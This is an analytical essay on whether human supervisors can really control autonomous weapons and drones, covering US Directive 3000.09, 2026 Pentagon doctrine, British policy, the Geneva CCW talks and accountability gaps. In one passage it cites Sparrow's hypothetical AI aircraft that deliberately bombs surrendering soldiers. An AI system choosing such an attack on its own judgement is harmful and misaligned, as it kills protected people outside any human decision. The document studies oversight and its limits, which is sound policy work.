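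Even a supervisor who is neither tired nor overloaded cannot veto an attack after the radio link fails. Enemies jam signals around the places they most want to defend, so the link tends to fail during the attacks that most need supervision. Suppose it fails on 5 per cent of test flights and in 70 per cent of attacks on a well-defended position. If the drone chooses its own target whenever it loses contact, a supervisor can veto its attacks on 95 per cent of test flights but in only 30 per cent of the real attacks. An army that tests the drone without jamming will greatly overestimate its control.

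Letting the drone finish only an attack that a person has approved is a reasonable compromise, as long as the time without contact is short. In ten seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres, and someone on foot covers about 14. In ten minutes, roughly the time that Kokhanovskyy's drones took to reach their search area, the car could be eight kilometres away and a family could have walked into a street that was empty at launch. A drone that turns back when it loses contact avoids that risk, but the enemy can then defeat it with a jammer, so armies are reluctant to rely on this approach.

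Defenders have nothing to jam when a drone has no link, as with the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Ukraine is increasingly relying on interceptors to shoot such drones down. Zaporizhzhia has also put up about 240 miles of netting, and people have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. If a sheet does confuse it, the drone may find nothing to attack, or it may choose something else nearby with no operator watching to stop it.

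## US Directive 3000.09 and the national rules that set the human's role

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 contains the main US rules for deciding in advance how a weapon will behave, such as what a drone will do when its radio link fails. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It covers armed systems from guided missiles to robots, but not cyber weapons, mines or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

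The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a weapon's design to leave the people who command and operate it "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though many people think it does, and the phrase does not appear in the text. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the reissue that the earlier version did not require one either, and that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy.

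A stricter rule would require an army to prove, before using a weapon, that the supervisor can refuse a mistaken attack in time. Patriot crews had the right to refuse in 2003, but nobody had tested whether they could spot the computer's errors. Parts of the American and British rules come close to requiring this proof, but none does.

### What counts as appropriate judgement

The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 white paper, the US government called the word flexible, because the right level of judgement varies between weapons and even between the functions of one weapon. Judgement is also broader than control. A commander can exercise it by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, so a weapon that nobody can stop after launch may still comply.

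The wording is flexible for a sensible reason. If the Pentagon required a person to approve every shot, a ship's gun might fire too late to save the ship, but requiring only a veto would be a low standard for an attack planned days ahead. Still, nothing in the directive entitles operators to more time when they have too little.

The directive requires controls that trained operators can easily understand, and the weapon must show its status and have clear steps for switching functions on and off. It must also complete an attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. The 2012 edition limited only the time. The area limit matters for drones that search for targets, although a commander can still choose a large area.

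The definitions also limit what counts as a human choice of target. If an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, the weapon that attacks it is still semi-autonomous. A model of tank is not such a group, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of that model is autonomous, even though a person picked the model.

The 2023 edition dropped the earlier ban on uncrewed semi-autonomous weapons picking new targets when they lose contact. This probably matters less than it seems, because under both editions a weapon designed to start choosing targets after losing contact would generally need senior approval.

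### Senior reviews and the weapons that skip them

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials at each of two stages.

| Stage | Who must approve | Some of what they must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows appropriate human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to anyone who is not a target |
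| Before fielding (operational use) | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Tests covered realistic conditions, operators have adequate training, and engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |

Lawyers must also review the weapon at both stages. If its software, missions, surroundings or targets later change substantially, it needs a new senior review.

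The directive's review before fielding comes closest to requiring proof that a supervisor could veto an attack in time. Officials must verify that the weapon's capabilities, controls, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement. But they may accept judgement that a commander exercises hours before the attack. The directive also sets no minimum for how long operators must have to veto an attack, or for how many false targets they must catch.

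It is also unclear how often officials have carried out the review. Human Rights Watch noted that by 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through it. In January 2023 a Pentagon official told campaigners at a briefing that he could not comment on individual weapons. Congress has since required a yearly report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

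- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that are very fast or very numerous
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

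The two exemptions for operator-supervised weapons apply only if the weapons select equipment, not people, as targets.

The exemption for fast or numerous attacks applies where operators have the least time to intervene. A weapon whose operator has only a few seconds to stop an autonomous attack may not need the six senior approvals that might be required if the operator had several minutes. This makes some sense, since waiting can kill the crew. Exempt weapons must still pass ordinary tests and legal reviews, and the Pentagon must document why they are exempt.

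Limiting the targets to equipment is weak protection for people, though, because equipment can have people inside, like the Tornado and the F/A-18 that Patriots shot down. A weapon like the Patriot defending a base in automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption. The Pentagon could keep the exemption from the full review and still require a test of how many false tracks a crew can stop the weapon from firing on at realistic speeds. If the crew can stop almost none, the commander would at least know to rely on controlling the airspace and the use of automatic mode instead of on the operator's veto.

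The 2023 edition also extended the exemptions to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn, quoted in Breaking Defense, said this made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, a four-legged robot. The argument for speed is weaker here, because waiting too long risks a machine rather than a crew. Yet this exemption does not require incoming attacks to be fast or numerous.

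The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 edition did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, although another part of the directive still requires lawyers to review every such weapon. The Pentagon must now tell Congress when it grants a waiver.

### New pressure on the rules in 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg's reporters read the document, and NDTV carried their report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says a human initiates actions in current systems, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI output without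 human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines without providing them.

A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine is about the future. But the directive doesn't require the practice the official described, so the Pentagon could abandon it without breaking its own rules.

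On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete the update and required a yearly review afterwards. The update is meant to keep pace with AI and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also requires AI to be reliable, steerable and controllable. An army could meet all of these good aims without measuring whether an operator has time to refuse.

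At the end of September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes it as a response to a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story about his speech, does not mention a new edition of the directive, but this is only weak evidence that the Pentagon had missed its deadline.

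Two days before the speech, Hegseth had signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Delay is dangerous when armed drones are attacking a base, but if only refusals need an explanation, officials may approve doubtful weapons to avoid justifying themselves. Sensibly, under the memo, delivering a weapon counts as a success only once operators have the training to use it safely.

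The Pentagon has also clashed with Anthropic over who may limit the use of AI. Anthropic provides AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. NDTV reports that Anthropic insisted the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon maintains that its commanders already make every decision. According to Crowell & Moring, Trump's memorandum orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how it uses their products. By the start of October, an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, C4ISRNET reported.

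Each side has a reasonable concern. An army can't base its plans on software that a company might restrict during a war, and an elected government has more right than a supplier to decide how its forces fight. But that right doesn't make the software more reliable, and the company that built it may know its faults best. Anthropic's condition is also weaker than it sounds, because people made the final decisions in Gaza and at Minab too.

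### What the Senate draft would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the yearly defence act on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law and make the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to stop these weapons.

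Several of the new requirements address failures in earlier incidents.

| Requirement in the draft | A failure it might have helped with | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An operator can supervise the weapon and intervene or end the attack | Nobody could recall the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia | How much time the operator must have |
| Fail-safes allow manual control | A Patriot in automatic mode fired when an officer only wanted it ready | Whether a person can take over in time |
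| Operators get adequate monitoring data | The large screens on the Vincennes did not show altitude in real time | What counts as adequate |
| The weapon keeps records of how it selected targets | The data recorders of a Patriot battalion were not working | Who checks that the records exist |
| The Pentagon collects reports of failures and near misses | Units in Kuwait never heard about false missile tracks in Jordan | Whether the reports reach crews quickly |

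The repository of incidents may be the most useful addition, because a crew that knows how its weapon has failed elsewhere can watch for the same failure. A warning from Jordan might have made the battery crews in Iraq more cautious.

The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to start a nuclear launch. It would not ban AI from helping to choose targets for nuclear weapons, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. Keeping the launch decision with a person is sensible, but it doesn't give that person more time or better information when a warning arrives.

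The draft requires a way to intervene, but not proof that intervention works. A test could supply that proof by showing crews false targets at combat speed and counting how many they stop before the weapon fires. Such a test needs to be large. If a crew stops every one of *n* false targets, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

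Highest failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

A crew that spots all 30 false targets in a test could still miss one in ten in the long run. Showing that the miss rate is probably below one in a hundred takes about 300 false targets without a miss. Even then, the result applies only to crews, workloads and errors like those in the test.

The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds in the same year, so the office might lack the staff to do this properly. The draft is still a committee's text, and its rules on autonomy would bind the Pentagon only if they remain in the final act.

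### The British debate

British policy is about as flexible as American policy. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that select and attack targets. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, an Italian news report, interprets this to mean that a person should make the decision to kill, but adds that the wording could mean almost anything.

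The ministry began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026 because it considered them out of date. Some British officials are considering dropping the requirement that a person always choose the target, and Semafor reports that other NATO countries are debating similar changes. In June Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said the military must be able to take the human out of the loop when necessary. The government meanwhile maintained that it did not intend to develop weapons that kill without human control.

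The policy's vagueness makes it hard for Parliament to tell how large a change this would be. If "context-appropriate" already allows a weapon to pick its own target in some contexts, the officials may only be discussing whether to use a freedom the policy already gives them. If ministers have always understood it to require a human choice, they would be giving up a real safeguard.

Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, repeated the official wording in a recent answer to Parliament. According to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, he promised "context-appropriate human involvement" and said people must remain responsible for decisions to use force. He also pointed out that autonomous weapons can reduce risks to soldiers and work where an enemy blocks access. His answer does not commit the ministry to showing that a supervisor could stop an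 attack.

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a University of Birmingham commission in 2014 that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from fighters. According to Vesti, a Bulgarian news site, he told the Guardian in 2026 that he had come to support more autonomy because of faster warfare and generative AI. He now thinks software could apply the moral rules that armed forces already use, with people on the loop instead of in it.

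Omand's proposal would let people settle some hard questions calmly before a battle, but a weapon with a moral framework for treating civilians would still have to recognise them. In the case of Iran Air 655, everyone involved already agreed that the crew should not shoot down an airliner, but they misidentified the aircraft.

TecnoAndroid reports that in May 2026 a Ukrainian drone mistakenly hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Russian jamming may have disrupted the drone's autonomous systems, though nobody has confirmed this. That possibility is a reason to test such a weapon under jamming before a government removes the person who might call it back.

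Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, write that Britain's new government has since become even more ambitious about military AI. A useful guardrail would be to publish the contexts in which a person does not have to choose the target, and the test results that justify each one.

### Does the side that waits for approval lose?

The usual reason for relaxing these rules is that an opponent might not wait for human approval. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that software can gather and analyse information almost instantly, but if a person must decide, the process can go no faster than that person. An opponent who removes the person can act many times faster.

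Its best evidence comes from cybersecurity. An industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. The average fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025, and less than a day in 2026. If attackers need only hours, a defender who waits for someone to review each repair may be too late. But a bad repair to an isolated computer can usually be undone, unlike a missile strike, and the piece warns against treating the two alike.

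How much time an army saves by removing approval depends on how long everything else takes:

Share of time saved = approval time/(approval time + time for all other steps)

With invented but plausible times:

| Task | All other steps | Approval | Time saved by removing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots at a missile | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 50% |
| A drone flies to a vehicle and attacks it | 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 5% |
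| Planners prepare a strike on a known building | 6 hours | 15 minutes | 4% |

Speed is therefore a strong argument for quick or automatic approval in missile defence, but a much weaker one for most planned attacks. It can still matter in some attacks. If two drones are hunting each other's launch teams, the one that attacks 30 seconds earlier may win. Speed also matters when a mobile missile launcher is about to drive away. These cases are better reasons for quick or automatic approval than a general claim that war is getting faster.

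In other cases, something other than the final approval limits the pace. Israel's air force ran short of targets after using up much of its vetted bank within days, and hours often passed between a check and the strike. At Minab the military had years to correct its records. Ukraine wants more autonomy mainly because of jamming and a shortage of operators, which faster decisions wouldn't solve. Logistics can also set the limit, since an army with 50 missiles to fire today gains nothing from approving 500 targets.

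Acting faster also helps only if the attacks hit the right targets. After the Patriot killed Nathan White, commands became so wary of the system that they practically took it out of the war. An army that wants to use automatic weapons at full speed needs its pilots and commanders to trust them, and it can lose that trust through mistakes.

The Cipher Brief article is as critical of nominal supervision as of excessive caution. If reviewers cannot check the software's reasoning, their approval slows the attack without making it safer. The article recommends either slowing the system enough for a real review or admitting that the decision is autonomous and designing the controls to match. This is a better choice than the usual one between speed and safety, and it would require armies to find out what their supervisors can do. The article also concedes that the evidence needed to trust most of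 these systems does not yet exist.

Some officers still think people should make the decision. A senior US special operations officer warned that troops must take care that AI uses violence "only where we intend it", according to Semafor. Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues this more fully, drawing on a mistake he made.

In August 2009, Ramos's platoon was 20 hours into a mountain firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports. He still opposes letting it decide in close ground combat, where a person crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured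 or planting a bomb. Telling these apart requires judging people's intentions, an ability he thinks computers structurally lack.

His story is mixed evidence for that conclusion, because an experienced human with good information got the decision wrong. It is stronger evidence for using software that questions a decision than for relying on human judgement alone. His claim that computers can never make such judgements is also hard to establish. But his practical point doesn't depend on that claim, because an army that wants software to make these decisions should first show that the software can make them.

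Ramos would allow more autonomy at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, because fewer things there can confuse a sensor. That is reasonable for empty sea but less convincing for the sky, since Flight 655 was in an air corridor and the Patriots in Iraq had thousands of friendly flights overhead for every missile they engaged.

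## The Geneva talks and control exercised before launch

Under national rules, each government decides how much control a person must have over a weapon. Many governments also want an international rule, and they have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause excessive suffering. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, and campaigners want to add one on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

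The drafts written in Geneva rely largely on limits that people set in advance, such as where a weapon may attack and for how long. They do not require a person to approve each attack. Such limits can still work when a supervisor has no time to intervene or no radio link, but the person who sets them cannot see the attack that follows.

### What the experts agreed in September

The convention's expert group, chaired by Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met formally for 30 days over three years. Its task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

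The report first needed a definition of autonomous weapons. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the version that went into the final session, which covered weapons able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without any action by the operator. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch put on record that the group understood the final wording to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. A weapon with an automatic mode, such as the Patriot, would therefore probably count even when its crew approves every shot.

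In den Bosch also explained that a human has chosen the target if the people planning an attack picked out a group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and "the system itself determines which objects to identify, select and engage", the weapon is autonomous. The US directive makes nearly the same distinction.

Earlier drafts required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a vague phrase much like the one in British policy. By the last day, Türkiye's delegate was calling the text's wording "control and human judgment". States disagree about what the wording requires. Türkiye stated for the record that it does not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. The requirement would rule out very little if states could choose the forms and methods of control for themselves, as Russia told a preparatory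 meeting a week later that they should, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the group's draft from December 2025, prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". (IHL is international humanitarian law, the law of war.) It also provided for limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and number of attacks. The group's 2023 report had already called for limits on targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

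JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* quotes a similar list from the chair's summary of April 2026. The list calls for a responsible chain of command, effects that people can anticipate and control, and "a defined perimeter". The weapon must not be able to significantly change its own mission parameters, and people must be able to deactivate it in time.

Much of the text became weaker before the group adopted it. The December draft said states "shall refrain from manufacturing" or acquiring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. The day before adoption, In den Bosch removed that paragraph. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

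Russia, the United States and others then obtained further cuts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, or the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch did not list the limits on area or the provision for deactivation among the cuts, but this is only weak evidence that they survived unchanged.

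The loss of predictability and reliability matters most for control before launch, because a commander who cannot call a weapon back has to know beforehand what it will do. As In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting, the final text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects. But a commander could understand that a weapon is unreliable and use it anyway.

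### The November conference

The convention's members hold a Review Conference every five years, and the seventh met from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. Three campaign groups had asked in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Brazil and six other states formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, Khaama Press reports, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, even though its army has some of the strongest reasons to want autonomous drones.

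The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, Anews reports. She acknowledged that it fell short of the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down". Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not settle what the experts had left open.

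The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons and forbids attacks on civilians, but it does not specify how long a weapon may search for a target or how large an area it may cover. A treaty that left those limits to each state would add little to existing law, so the content of the limits matters at least as much as whether they are binding.

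Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate somewhere else. The ICRC pointed to an October resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states supported in a committee of the UN General Assembly. No single state can block a vote there. States negotiated the ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention in the 1990s, but the United States and Russia never joined that treaty. Russia already calls discussion of autonomous weapons in other forums counterproductive.

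### Four ways to move control forward

If nobody can judge each attack in time, people have to exercise control earlier or give it up. Armies have long made decisions they could not take back, such as firing an artillery shell. Anti-personnel mines show that control exercised in advance can fail badly. A mine stays where a soldier put it, so it threatens only a tiny area, but it has no time limit and explodes under anyone who steps on it.

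The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. It gives its reasons in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a response to the group's July draft. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also expects that police forces, armed groups and criminals could get hold of these weapons.

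The ICRC wants to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude, for example, a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to carrying civilians. A sensor can recognise a bus but probably not who is using it that day, whereas a tank is nearly always a military object. The restriction was in earlier drafts but was gone by July, and the ICRC asked the group to restore it.

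In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof looks at the whole targeting process and concludes that an organisation can control an attack even if the last person to act has little to decide. A pilot who drops a guided bomb on a building may know the target only as a set of coordinates, because other people have already set the aim of the campaign, studied the building, estimated the risk to civilians and chosen the bomb. This accurately describes how modern air forces work, but spreading control over a process helps only if someone in it has the evidence and is responsible for checking it. The strike on the school at Minab was also the work of many people, and none of them corrected the record.

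Mary Cummings, who ran several of the experiments on supervising drones, proposed "meaningful human certification" in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She argues that people are too slow and error-prone for last-second approval to be a good safeguard. She would instead have people decide the purpose of an attack and certify, through testing, that the weapon can identify its targets at least as well as a person would. This standard can be measured, but it protects people only if a bad result keeps a weapon out of use. The Army kept using the Patriot's automatic mode despite tests that had exposed its misclassifications.

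The newest proposal gives the machine the most freedom. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "control" assumes simple machines and a human who micromanages them. They would adapt mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A leader explains the operation's purpose, the result wanted and the risk to accept, sets rules and constraints, then monitors progress while subordinates work out how to achieve the result.

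Mission command works because subordinates understand what the order is for. A soldier told to stop enemy armour in a valley would probably hold fire on an armoured ambulance, even if nobody had mentioned ambulances. Software might fire unless someone had thought of ambulances in advance. Hepworth and colleagues rate machines "Yes and No" on a number of the principles of mission command. The proposal describes a relationship that armies may want with their machines but have not yet shown to be safe.

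### Thirty minutes over four square kilometres

An invented example shows how much a commander can control in advance. Scouts have seen enemy tanks in a valley, and the commander sends a munition to find them. It may attack only armoured vehicles inside a square two kilometres on each side, and switches itself off after 30 minutes. Under In den Bosch's reading this is an autonomous weapon, because the munition picks the specific vehicle from a class of targets the commander has chosen.

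At launch the commander can know the terrain, the positions of friendly troops, how the software performed in tests and what the latest drone footage shows. If the footage shows four tanks and an empty farm, an attack at that moment would probably hit a tank. But a vehicle driving at 30 km/h can cover 15 km in half an hour, so one that was nowhere near the square at launch could be inside it before the munition switches off. The area such a vehicle could start from is roughly:

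Area = *s*² + 4*sr* + π*r*²

Here *s* is the length of the square's side, and *r* is how far the vehicle can travel in the time allowed.

| Time limit | Distance a vehicle can cover | Area it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 km | 44 square km |
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 123 square km |
| 30 minutes | 15 km | 831 square km |

The formula assumes that vehicles can drive straight to the square, so real roads and rivers would make the area smaller. Still, with a 30-minute limit, the commander may need information on an area about 200 times as large as the one the munition is allowed to attack.

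Shortening the time limit reduces the area the commander has to worry about far more than shrinking the square does. A ten-minute limit cuts that area by 85 per cent, while a square a quarter of the size cuts it by only about 8 per cent, although fewer vehicles would then pass through the square. Older footage also enlarges the area. If the footage was already 20 minutes old at launch, vehicles have had 50 minutes to move by the end of the time limit, and the area grows to about 2,170 square km.

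Each limit prevents some errors and leaves others.

| Limit | An error it can prevent | An error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles only | Attacking a bus that the software recognises as a bus | Attacking an armoured ambulance, or a tractor that the software takes for a tank |
| Four square km | Attacking a convoy in the next valley | Attacking something that has just driven into the square |
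| 30 minutes | Attacking a vehicle that arrives the next day | Attacking a crew that surrendered ten minutes after launch |
| One attack | Repeating a mistake | Making the first one |
| Deactivation by radio | An attack that the commander realises in time is wrong | An attack after jamming has cut the link |

A munition that destroys itself can attack only once, so a limit on the number of attacks matters mainly when a commander launches many. Twelve munitions with the same flaw could make the same mistake twelve times. A built-in timer works without a radio link. The boundary of the square is less dependable, because an enemy who interferes with satellite navigation might cause the munition to miscalculate its position.

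Certification would give the commander some information about the software, but whether this launch is acceptable also depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. If the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for an armoured one, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.5 per cent when one civilian vehicle passes through the square during the search, and about 18 per cent when 40 do.

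In the JURIST commentary, Elliot Winter, who teaches international law at Newcastle University, points out that the chair's April list provides for deactivating a weapon but leaves open how far an operator must be able to intervene in an attack. He cites a literature survey by Amanda Musco Eklund, in which the proposed standards run from an ability to cancel or change attacks to direct control "at all times". Winter prefers the strict end of that range. For this munition, that would mean a person watching video throughout the half hour, who would spot the ambulance and the surrendering crew if the link held. This requirement would also rule out the munition wherever the enemy can jam the link, which is where armies most want it.

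### A class of targets or this target

A commander who approves a class of targets has not assessed the particular vehicle that the munition hits. The law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, and the commander in the example verified four tanks on a screen. If a fifth vehicle arrives 25 minutes later, only software has checked it. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari calls the capacity to select a target without a human the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon, and asks what the duty to verify targets requires of such a weapon.

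In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic replies that the difference may not matter morally. She compares an operator who identifies one enemy fighter with one who draws a box on a map and describes the fighters to attack inside it. If their information is equally good, she sees no significant moral difference. She would keep a person confirming each target only if that works better.

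She also doubts that the final confirmation is always as important as people think. In CODE, an American programme for groups of drones, a person draws the box, confirms each target and accepts the plan of attack. When operators in tests distrust correct results, developers change the screen or the training until the operators accept those results. After enough of these changes, confirmation may involve very little judgement, and drawing the box could be the decision that still gets the most thought.

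Davidovic is right that being present at the last moment has no value by itself, as B.'s 20-second checks of Lavender's names showed. But her argument assumes equally good information, and in her example the commander's would usually be worse. Someone watching the fifth vehicle on video could see a red cross on its side or a white flag, while the commander knew only that it might be armoured and might come.

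The objection is therefore stronger in some places than in others. A commander can reasonably approve a class of targets if they would also approve an attack on anything likely to fit the description in that area before the time runs out. That condition could hold for half an hour in a valley far behind enemy lines, with no civilians or medical vehicles nearby. It would not hold at all on a road that armoured ambulances use to reach a hospital, so the commander would have to choose a different area, send a weapon that a pilot can steer until impact, or wait.

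## Who answers when the supervisor could not have stopped the attack

If the munition in the valley hits an ambulance, investigators know whom to question, because one commander chose the area, the time limit and the kind of target. Responsibility is harder to assign when an army has someone approve or watch each attack but that person has no real chance of stopping a wrong one. This can create an accountability gap, meaning a wrongful harm for which nobody can fairly or lawfully be held responsible.

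### The argument for a gap

The argument began with civilian machines. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias held that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do about them. A machine's instructions normally determine who meets these conditions. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

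A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither its operator nor its programmer could predict. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from experience which ground is safe, then drives into a hole. The operator gave no bad command and the programmer's method was sound, so it would be unfair to blame either.

Society often shares the cost of such accidents through taxes or insurance, as Matthias points out. That may do for a lost rover, but Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that someone must answer for deaths in war. His example is an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would cost too much. The argument runs roughly as follows:

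1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. Nobody can justly answer for a decision they could neither predict nor control.
3. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less its designers and commander can predict or control its decisions.
4. The weapon cannot answer for itself, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.
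5. So at some level of autonomy nobody can justly answer for the deaths, and armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy, whose families are entitled to know who decided to kill and why. He accepts that every war includes accidents that are nobody's fault, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame. He compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape the commander's control but too young to bear responsibility.

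Keeping a human in the loop seems to settle who is responsible, because someone decides on each attack. A human on the loop can at least answer for failing to veto one. Sparrow agreed that requiring approval would work in the short to medium term, but he predicted that armies would give it up as fighting became faster and enemies attacked the communication links.

Responsibility can be unclear even when a human has the last word. A fighter pilot may shoot because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile, and it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible if the computer was wrong. The Patriot crews were in much the same position in 2003. This problem doesn't require a machine with aims of its own. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes the responsibility gap as covering both attacks by an algorithm and attacks by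 a human who relies on one.

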